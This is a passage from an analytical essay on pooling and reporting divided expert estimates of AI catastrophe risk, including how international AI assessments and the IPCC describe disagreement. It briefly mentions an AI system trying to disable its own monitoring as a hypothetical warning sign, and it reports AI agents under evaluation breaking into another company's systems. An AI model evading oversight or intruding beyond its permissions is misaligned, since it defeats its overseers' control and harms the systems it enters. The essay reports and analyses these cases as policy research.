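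Expert judgments can be pooled even when the experts disagree. Cooke (2007) points out that agencies seek expert judgment when a question is uncertain, so the experts will typically differ, and that the scientific method is the way for them to reach agreement. Elkin and Pettigrew list several purposes for pooling, including advising a policymaker and tracking a group's accuracy, and conclude that no one formula suits them all.

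Keith (*When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, 1996) and Morgan (*Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a 2014 talk) advise against combining the judgments of experts who disagree about the underlying model. Both had collected judgments from climate scientists. Morgan warns that the combined distribution may not represent anybody's judgment, and prefers to show the range of answers. The warning is strongest for non-linear models, whose output isn't proportional to their input. In the model of a two-step cyberattack, for example, averaging each step separately distorted the result.

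Morgan also chooses experts to cover every major perspective in a field, without trying to match how many people hold each one. Giving every expert on such a panel a tenth of the weight is unjustified, because the organiser decided how large each camp would be. The alternative is to run the whole analysis once for each model. If the agency would make the same decision at 1% and at 50%, it doesn't need a pooled figure. But if its threshold is 10%, the two models lead to opposite decisions, and the agency again needs a way to choose between them.

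Another approach is to replace the single number with a range of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that if one person answers 20% and another 40%, the group's opinion could be the interval from 20% to 40%. The agency's range would run from 1% to 50%. This favours neither camp and needs no weights, but it hides the split, since a panel spread evenly between 1% and 50% would have the same range. One eccentric expert can also widen it. The range doesn't settle whether to pay for protection either, because the 10% threshold lies inside it. The agency could always prepare for the upper end, but then a single alarming answer could commit it to almost any precaution.

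In *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill (2026) makes the range of probabilities a decision-maker uses depend on the stakes. Hill represents each expert's beliefs by nested sets of probabilities, and the expert is more confident in the wider sets. For example, an expert might be fairly confident that a risk is between 1% and 3%, and much more confident that it is between 0.1% and 20%. A more important decision calls for more confidence, so the decision-maker uses a wider set.

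*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes two numbers called Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely don't. The gap between the two numbers is due to ignorance, in this case about the three sides you haven't seen.

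An expert on AI can divide 100% among evidence for a catastrophe (Belief), evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn leaves out ignorance and calculates the probability of a catastrophe by dividing Belief by the sum of Belief and the evidence against. Before the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant gave a probability 250 times the median sceptic's, but Lohn shows that both could have had the same Belief.

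| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

If the participants really held the views these numbers describe, they would agree about the case for a catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they didn't know. Nobody asked them for these numbers, though, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their Beliefs differed. The proposal is still easy to try, because it adds only two questions to a survey, one on how strong the evidence for the outcome is and one on how strong the evidence against it is.

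Combining the answers is harder. Suppose the agency treats each camp as one independent witness and assigns nothing to ignorance. The low camp puts 1% on catastrophe and 99% on no catastrophe, while the high camp puts 50% on each. Multiplying the matching figures gives 0.5% for agreement on catastrophe and 49.5% for agreement on no catastrophe, and the remaining 50% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 1%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.5% and a Plausibility of 50.5%. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

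Both rules are also wrong for experts who share their evidence. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts with Beliefs of 4.5% and 6% have a combined Belief of almost 8% if they are independent, but only 5.2% if they judged the same material.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI in public policy at all. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify these estimates. There are no past cases to count, so a forecaster would need a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but there is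 no comparable theory of AI.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but would describe current technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

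Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows and reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the error affects few questions and barely changes the score on each, so an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of detecting it with the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, the observer would need about a trillion. Averaging many forecasters' estimates doesn't remove a bias they share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect an upward one, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

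Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of numerical risk estimates is strong, and a lasting split supports it, because neither camp has managed to justify its figure to the other. Their policy conclusion is less secure. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and expect such restrictions to increase the risk. A reader commenting on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

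Describing the risk in words instead of numbers wouldn't remove the disagreement. Morgan reports that when members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to everyday words, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude. Two camps could agree that a catastrophe is "unlikely" while one means 1% and the other means one in a million.

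O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that probability surveys mask the uncertainty and diversity among scientists. This is a fair criticism of a published average, but a chart of every expert's answer would show the diversity.

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because forecasters can build a measurable track record on them. Such forecasts also give risk assessors a way to use a disagreement that neither camp can resolve by argument.

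### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose the agency can watch for a warning sign, such as tests catching a leading AI system trying to disable its own monitoring within two years. The sign has a probability of 0.2 if the low camp's model is right and 0.8 if the high camp's is. The agency gives the models weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the chance of seeing the sign is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44.

If the sign appears, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the high camp's model from 0.4 to 0.32/0.44, or 0.727. The pooled risk rises from 20.6% to 0.273 × 1% + 0.727 × 50% = 36.6%. If the sign doesn't appear, the weight on the high camp's model falls to 0.08/0.56, or 0.143, and the pooled risk falls to 8.0%.

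As before, full protection costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 100. If the agency waits, it should pay for protection when the sign appears, because the probability of catastrophe is then 36.6%, above the 10% threshold, and go without it otherwise. The table compares the expected costs of this plan, protecting at once and never protecting.

| Plan | If the low camp's model is right | If the high camp's model is right | Weighted average |
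|---|---|---|---|
| Protect now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Never protect | 1 | 50 | 20.6 |
| Wait for the sign | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 | 8.88 |

Waiting costs 1.12 less on average than protecting now, the better of the other two plans. If all ten experts had instead answered 20.6%, using a single model in which the sign was irrelevant, the pooled risk would be the same. But the agency would then buy protection whether or not the sign appeared, so waiting for the sign would be worth nothing.

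This calculation conveniently assumes that the sign comes before any catastrophe, that protection works perfectly and costs no more later, and that looking for the sign is free. It also assumes that both camps accept the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and that the sign is evidence only about which model is right. If even 8% of the danger came before the agency could look for the sign, waiting would cost more than protecting immediately.

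Such an informative sign may also be hard to find. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, a typical pair of opponents gave chances of 15% and 31.5% to the most useful finding they could identify. If the agency used those figures, its pooled risk estimate would still be 18% if the finding didn't appear. The agency would pay for protection whether or not the finding appeared, so waiting would again be worth nothing.

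The weights matter just as much. The agency took 0.6 and 0.4 from the sizes of the camps, which would be reasonable if each expert were equally likely to have the right model. But a camp can also be large because its members trained together or because the organiser knew them. Waiting would be worth 4.16 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but nothing with equal weights, because the risk would then be 10.8% even without the sign. It would be better to base the weights on how well each model has predicted earlier developments in AI, and the agency should check whether its decision would change under other plausible weights.

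The agency can also compare the plans without any weights. Waiting costs at most 8 more than the best choice for whichever model is right, while protecting now can cost 9 more and never protecting can cost 40 more. The agency would therefore wait if it wanted to limit this extra cost, known as regret. It would protect now if it wanted the lowest total cost in the worst case, since that plan never costs more than 10.

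### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Waiting isn't either camp's first choice in this example. The low camp would prefer never to pay, and the high camp to pay at once. In other cases both camps may favour the same action for different reasons. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that it doesn't oblige a decision-maker to follow the shared preference, so the disagreement can still matter to the agency.

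In Mongin's example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The others love it and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing much. Their forecasts contradict each other, so they can't all get what they want.

AI policy could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of a panel wants AI development to slow down and thinks a licensing scheme has an 80% chance of slowing it. The other half wants faster development and thinks the scheme has an 80% chance of speeding it up by building public trust. If each side values the result it wants at +1 and the opposite at −1, each expects a benefit of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. But their probabilities average 50% for each result and their values average zero, so an assessor who used the averages would consider the scheme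 worthless even though the whole panel supports it.

The conflict extends beyond averaging. Mongin describes a theorem that applies when people differ enough in both their probabilities and their values. A decision-maker with one consistent set of probabilities and one of values can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one person's probabilities or values. If the requirement to respect unanimous preferences is made stricter, no such decision-maker can meet it.

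Agreement on a probability can be spurious too. Hill imagines two central bankers, Laura and Ray, considering a rise in interest rates. Laura, a labour specialist, gives a 90% chance that the rise will do little harm to the labour market and a 10% chance that it will do little harm to real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, gives the opposite figures. Each gives a 9% chance that both sectors will escape serious harm, so every weighted average of their answers is also 9%. If the bank used each banker's figure for their own speciality, and the two effects were independent, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

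Two AI experts could both put the risk of catastrophe at 9% but disagree sharply about whether AI will gain dangerous abilities and whether safeguards will fail. A panel whose overall estimates cluster around one value may therefore contain a split that the assessor will find only by asking about each step.

The agency can test whether agreement on a policy is worth relying on by assessing the policy separately under each camp's model. Better security against the theft of AI models might pass, if it prevents enough ordinary crime to justify its cost even when the risk of catastrophe is 1%. The licensing scheme would fail, because whether it sped up AI development or slowed it down, half of its supporters would regret it.

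## How official assessments report disagreement

Ministers and officials rarely see experts' individual estimates of AI risk. They read an assessment, often only its summary, after its writers and reviewers have settled the wording. The latest summaries of the two main international assessments of AI don't mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, has more exact ways to report disagreement, but some of them depend on evidence that AI researchers don't have.

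### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Two short updates came out between the full editions.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the interim version and the first full edition. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The countries at the summit and the UN nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus among the panel's members, but the rules don't define consensus. If the panel can't agree, the Chair decides the wording. Members who still disagree with a near-final draft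 can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This protects a minority better than a consensus threshold does, because readers can see the objection. But the rules give this right only to nominees of countries and the UN, not to the writers or senior advisers, who disagree among themselves. The senior advisers to both full editions include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have co-written papers that the 2026 edition cites for the view that AI could plausibly cause human extinction. They also include Arvind Narayanan, who considers estimates of that risk too unreliable for policy, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. Readers can't tell which parts of the text any of them would dispute.

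Neither full edition has an appendix of differing views. The panel may have been content with the text, or members who objected may have got the wording changed in private. The panel's role also seems to have narrowed. In the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the panel had provided "technical feedback only", and the second update and the 2026 edition use the same phrase. The 2026 edition's account of its procedure doesn't mention a right to publish a dissent. The writers had "full discretion" over the content and took up reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. A country that nominates nobody can't object through the panel. The United States had a nominee in 2025 but isn't among the nominating countries listed in 2026.

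Both editions carry a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Chair or any particular contributor. Like a pooled estimate, it may not match any one person's opinion.

In the foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), Bengio acknowledged that experts disagree about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, especially future systems. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), stated that its 96 contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Its executive summary described three opinions about loss of control within the next several years. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

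That summary showed that opinion ranged widely, but not whether the middle group was the largest or only a handful of people. It named nobody and gave no reasons for the disagreement. The discussion of the pace of AI progress was better. It explained that experts disagree partly because they differ on whether more computing power and data will overcome the limits of current systems.

The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't mention the disagreement about loss of control. It says only that current systems can't cause such a scenario and that relevant abilities are improving. It could have included the dispute, since it has a sentence on economists' disagreement about jobs that describes what each side expects.

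According to the chapter on loss of control, expert opinion "varies greatly". The chapter describes two groups, experts who consider loss of control implausible and experts who consider it likely enough to deserve attention. The 2025 summary's third group, who thought it likely to occur, no longer appears separately. The sceptics argue that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The chapter cites six works for the view that AI could plausibly cause human extinction and four for the view that this is implausible. These counts don't show how many experts hold each view, and two of the four sceptical references survey or analyse sceptics' arguments.

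The chapter therefore gives the reasons for each side and hints through its references at who is on each, but it doesn't indicate how many experts each side has. It cites Field's survey and the 2023 AI Impacts survey to support the statement that experts disagree, but doesn't report their results. Both surveys had low response rates, which may be why the chapter omits the numbers. But words such as "some" and "others" could describe either an evenly divided field or one with a few dissenters.

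Elsewhere, the 2026 edition separates different possibilities. For AI capabilities in 2030, it presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today. It includes nothing similar for loss of control.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, and countries approved their appointment by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

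The UN's AI panel must document disagreements as well as consensus, but it started without rules for doing so. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules of procedure.

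The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a more explicit design. An advisory council would try to approve each annual report by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds majority. Members could add footnotes of dissent, so a report could be approved over a minority's objections and still record them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July with a disclaimer that describes the contents as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". Broad agreement could mean that 39 of the 40 members agree, or that only 25 do.

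The executive summary warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It doesn't mention disagreement about how likely loss of control is. Both camps could accept these two warnings, since someone who puts the risk at 1% may also think that nobody can guarantee safety. Like the statement that "an AI catastrophe cannot be ruled out", the warnings reflect real agreement but omit what the experts dispute.

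The panel is more open about conflicting evidence on jobs. It reports that employment fell by about 15%, in relative terms, among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the panel does not mention that the results may differ partly because the researchers studied different groups. The American figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations.

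In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) accuse the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and set out competing views with the basis for each. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from an opponent of the idea. The criticism is fair, although the panel had only four months and no rulebook, which made it hard to do better.

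The panel's second publication was a short brief on an incident in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present in this incident. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This describes the uncertainty carefully but doesn't show whether the panel's 40 members disagree about the risk.

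The brief also defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel includes any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they could easily regain control. An expert could therefore consider loss of control likely under the UN panel's definition but implausible under the safety report's.

The incident may have changed some experts' minds about loss of control. The safety report published in February can't serve as a baseline for measuring any change because it doesn't record how many contributors held each view.

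The two assessments are also not independent. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had contributed to the 2025 safety report. If both assessments reach the same conclusion, part of the reason may be that some of the same people helped write them.

### How the climate panel grades evidence and agreement

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN panel with the IPCC. The IPCC has far more elaborate procedures. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's leadership selects authors from among them. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors worked through more than 78,000 comments on their drafts.

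Governments accept the IPCC's long chapters as a whole, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The authors attend so they can object if new wording no longer matches the chapters. Governments try to reach consensus on every sentence, which gives a determined minority considerable power over the wording. If they can't agree, the IPCC's rules require that the differing views be explained and, on request, recorded. Tucker and colleagues call this approval process the IPCC's most serious independence problem. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

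The scientists use a fixed vocabulary to report their own disagreements. For each important finding, they grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two grades to judge their confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. If they can also estimate a probability, they express it in words with set meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "about as likely as not" means 33–66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%.

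Grading evidence and agreement separately shows readers when experts agree without much evidence. The IPCC's guidance to authors warns that groups can converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

The scale is less useful for detecting camps. The fictional agency's panel, split between 1% and 50%, would have low agreement, but so would a panel with widely scattered answers. The authors grade agreement by discussing the research rather than counting scientists, so readers don't learn how many are on each side. If the International AI Safety Report had graded the likelihood of loss of control this way, the result would probably have been "limited evidence, low agreement", which is hardly more informative than "varies greatly".

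The probability words would show the disagreement more clearly. The agency's low camp would call a catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely", while its high camp would call it "about as likely as not".

### The disputed ice sheets

The IPCC's sea-level projections show how an assessment can report a possibility that many of its authors doubt. Much of the ice in West Antarctica rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. Some scientists think that if the shelves break up, the ice cliffs left exposed could be so tall that they collapse under their own weight, one after another. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model that included this process. In their model, Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 if emissions stayed high. Other researchers pointed out that models could reproduce past sea levels without including cliff collapse.

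The IPCC had struggled for years with how to treat rapid ice loss. In 2007, it projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range left out future rapid changes in ice flow because the IPCC thought scientists understood them too poorly. The report disclosed the omission, but the top of the range was lower than the 88 centimetres in the previous report, so a reader who saw only the numbers could have concluded that the danger had shrunk. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that year, in *The Limits of Consensus*, that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had led it to highlight expected outcomes and play down extreme ones.

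The IPCC's 2021 report gives two projections of sea-level rise under very high emissions. The main one covers processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence. The other adds the disputed ice-sheet processes, in which the IPCC had low confidence. The table gives the rise above the 1995–2014 average.

| Projection for very high emissions | By 2100 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Main range | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |
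| With disputed ice-sheet processes (low confidence) | 0.63–1.60 m | 0.98–4.82 m |

The second projection also uses a later version of the ice-cliff model and an expert elicitation of 22 ice-sheet specialists. It combines the methods by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit rather than averaging the results, so the final range still reflects the most alarming method.

Governments also kept the high-end case when they approved the Summary for Policymakers. It states that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 can't be ruled out because ice-sheet processes are poorly understood, and its chart shows the case as a dashed line outside the shaded range. It doesn't report how many scientists take the case seriously or how probable it is, because the authors didn't think anyone could say.

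### Is consensus reporting worth its cost?

A single agreed text has advantages. Governments that have approved a summary line by line can't easily disown it later in negotiations. A minister can use one set of findings but not the separate opinions of 234 authors. Consensus also limits the influence of fringe views. If an assessment published every objection, a handful of dissenters could look like half the field, and a company or government that disliked the findings could cast doubt on them by finding just a few experts willing to object.

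However, this last argument doesn't support the current wording of the AI assessments. Writing that "some" experts believe one thing and "others" the opposite gives a fringe of 2% the same standing as half the profession. To keep a fringe view in proportion, an assessment has to indicate how many experts hold it.

The main criticism of consensus is that it leaves out extreme possibilities, because experts are least likely to agree on them. Sarma and colleagues write that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus". They point out that military planners prepare for severe contingencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is. An assessment that contains only what everyone accepts may omit the scenario that these planners most need to prepare for.

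Oppenheimer complained that a consensus text made an extreme outcome look too remote, but consensus reporting can also give extreme outcomes too much space. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel gives catastrophic risk and the most advanced AI too much prominence compared with the harms of existing systems, and they note that these priorities match the research interests of some of its best-known members. Without a record of who disagreed and why, outsiders can't check whether either complaint is justified in a particular case.

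### What AI assessors can borrow

The IPCC could separate its main range from the disputed case because climate scientists already agreed on much else. They use the same laws of physics and run dozens of models on the same emissions scenarios. They can test those models against more than a century of tide-gauge records, three decades of satellite measurements, and traces of ancient shorelines. The dispute over ice cliffs concerned one process within a system they otherwise understood fairly well.

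Experts on loss of control have no shared model and no such record, so there is no main range to separate the extreme case from. If the fictional agency published 1% as its main estimate and 50% as a low-confidence alternative, it would be siding with the experts who give low estimates, even though neither figure has strong evidence behind it. Making 50% the main estimate would be just as arbitrary. The agency could borrow the idea of two projections, but it would have to give both the same status.

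The IPCC's method suits AI risks that are only partly in dispute. For cybercrime, an assessor could use data from past breaches to estimate losses from familiar kinds of attack. The assessor could then add a separate case in which AI agents spread from one company's network to another without human help, to show what changes if the more worried experts are right.

Line-by-line approval by governments would be much harder to transfer to the UN's AI panel. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports, while the UN panel has to report every year. Oweke also recalls that richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments could influence the panel.

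A right to publish dissent would be easier to adopt because it needs neither shared models nor years of review, and the 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report already included one. Readers would at least see which panel members disagree and why, though a few footnotes couldn't show how the whole field is divided. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could introduce such a right before its next annual report, which will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

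## How to write up a divided result

An assessor can run a good survey and still mislead readers by misdescribing the answers. In 2025, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on LEAP, its monthly expert panel, mistakenly presented a forecast of votes as a probability.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, and asked experts what percentage of panellists would then choose each one as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report originally said that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of that scenario.

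These are different quantities. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 10%. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks 80% of panellists will say so. If it isn't, the expert thinks 15% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%,

which is more than twice the expert's probability. An expert who reported the most likely share would answer 15%. LEAP's scoring rule rewards the expected share, but few people would work that out in the middle of a survey.

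Asking about votes can also make a split look smaller. With the same assumptions about how panellists vote, an expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 1% should answer about 16%, and one who puts it at 50% should answer about 48%. Their answers differ by a factor of three, although their probabilities differ by a factor of fifty. An analyst also cannot work out the experts' average probability from the published average alone, because the conversion depends on what each expert assumed about the voting. If every expert made these assumptions, the published average of 23% of votes would correspond to an average probability of 12%. If they instead expected 95% of panellists to recognise rapid progress and 5% to see it where there was none, the same 23% would correspond to 20%.

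In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard, who spotted the error, compares it to reading a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win the election. The blogger titotal took up the criticism and argued that many respondents had probably misread the question too. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it.

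The institute's researchers defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Nobody could then score a direct forecast of progress, but a forecast of the panel's votes can be scored by counting them. Ezra Karger added that asking a stubborn expert what colleagues will say is useful because it separates that expert's view from the panel's. Karger also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error did not undermine the rest of the report, but replied that one answer can't separate the two views. An expert might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they expect the panellists to vote at random.

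By early December 2025, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but readers still can't tell from it which question the respondents thought they were answering. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about votes, which researchers can score. This would be better for studying disagreement because it would record what each expert believes.

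### How readers react when experts disagree

An agency that has described its numbers correctly may still hesitate to publish a split for fear that readers will stop trusting the experts. Psychologists have studied this by comparing experts who disagree with experts who all give the same wide range. In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found in three studies that people generally preferred the sources who agreed and considered conflicting sources less credible.

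Later experiments measured the size of the effect. In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (2019), Smithson, Priest and colleagues asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery. Two pairs of experts had each checked a collection of 20 works for forgeries. One pair agreed that, for example, between 8 and 12 works were genuine. In the other pair, one expert said 8 and the other said 12. Participants chose which pair to hire in future.

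In *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025), Zhu, Shou and colleagues had 100 British and American adults read about a medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. Some read that two bloggers both put the chance of a good result at 30–70%, while others read that one blogger put it at 30% and the other at 70%. In a second experiment, with 195 adults, the researchers used only the medicine and told some participants that the sources were doctors or politicians.

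Professionals may react differently. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 people at US insurance companies what they would charge to insure houses against flood, hurricane or fire. Two risk-modelling firms either both put the annual chance of damage at 1%, both put it between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, with one saying 0.5% and the other 2%.

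| Experiment | Measure | Experts agree on a range | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithson and colleagues, totals only | Share of hiring choices | 65% | 35% |
| Smithson and colleagues, verdict on every artwork | Share of hiring choices | 57% | 43% |
| Zhu and colleagues, four scenarios | Credibility out of 100 | 41 | 24 |
| Zhu and colleagues, medicine only | Credibility out of 100 | 51 | 38 |
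| Cabantous and colleagues | One-year premium, compared with an agreed 1% risk | 25% higher | 30% higher |

In the first of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, disagreement greatly reduced credibility, by about 0.8 standard deviations in each scenario. In the second, though, doctors who disagreed still scored higher than politicians who agreed (51 to 41), and 36% of participants considered the conflicting sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones. In the gallery experiment, the preference for agreeing experts was weaker when participants could see which artworks the experts disagreed about, which is some reason to show readers where experts disagree.

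The insurers charged more when they didn't know the probability, but it made little difference whether the uncertainty came from disagreement between the firms. The difference between the last two columns was not statistically significant for the three hazards together, and for fire the insurers charged 8% less when the firms disagreed. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007), an earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, did find higher premiums for conflicting estimates.

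People may also react less strongly to disagreement when they have nothing to compare it with. In the lottery experiments in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people treated conflicting estimates much like a range when they saw only one kind of uncertainty, but most avoided the conflicting estimates when they had to choose between the two. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) reports that only 22% chose the conflicting option in a direct comparison.

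A reader of one risk assessment is usually in the first situation, which makes a loss of trust less likely. But if the report says that some experts put the risk at 1% and others at 50%, the reader may conclude that the experts think it is somewhere between 1% and 50%. The report should therefore say how many experts, if any, gave answers in between. Dan and colleagues recommend stating explicitly that one source or the other is right. For AI risk, it is safer to say that the camps can't both be right, since both may be wrong.

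### Does disclosure lower trust?

Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, reviewed experiments and concluded that people often react badly to disagreement between experts, while numerical margins of error mostly do little harm to credibility. Vague verbal statements such as "there is some uncertainty" can reduce trust more than a numerical range does. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested verbal and numerical statements of uncertainty in four experiments and on the BBC News website. Participants' existing opinions on contested subjects such as immigration affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

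The evidence on how disagreement affects trust in experts is mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study in which experts were seen as less credible when half said that aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all agreed that the link was uncertain. But it also describes a study in which people trusted the medical profession more after reading articles where outside researchers, not the scientists who had done the work, pointed out the uncertainty.

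Hiding disagreement also has drawbacks. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines in which participants later learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Those who had first heard a confident message lost more trust than those who had heard an uncertain one. In another study, a strong consensus among experts reduced support for a policy among people who already distrusted scientists, possibly because they suspected collusion.

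These experiments covered subjects such as medicines, artworks and house insurance, so their results may not carry over to AI catastrophe. AI catastrophe is also an unusually bad outcome, and in Smithson's original studies people had hardly any preference between conflict and vagueness when the outcome was bad, though they still considered the conflicting sources less credible.

The experiments do not give an agency a good reason to hide a split among its experts. Saying that they agree on a range of 1% to 50% would be better received, but it would be false. Some loss of trust is also justified, since at least one camp must be badly wrong. The agency can explain why the question is hard and what each camp's estimate is based on, to try to keep readers from concluding that the experts are incompetent or dishonest.

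### Keeping a small camp in proportion

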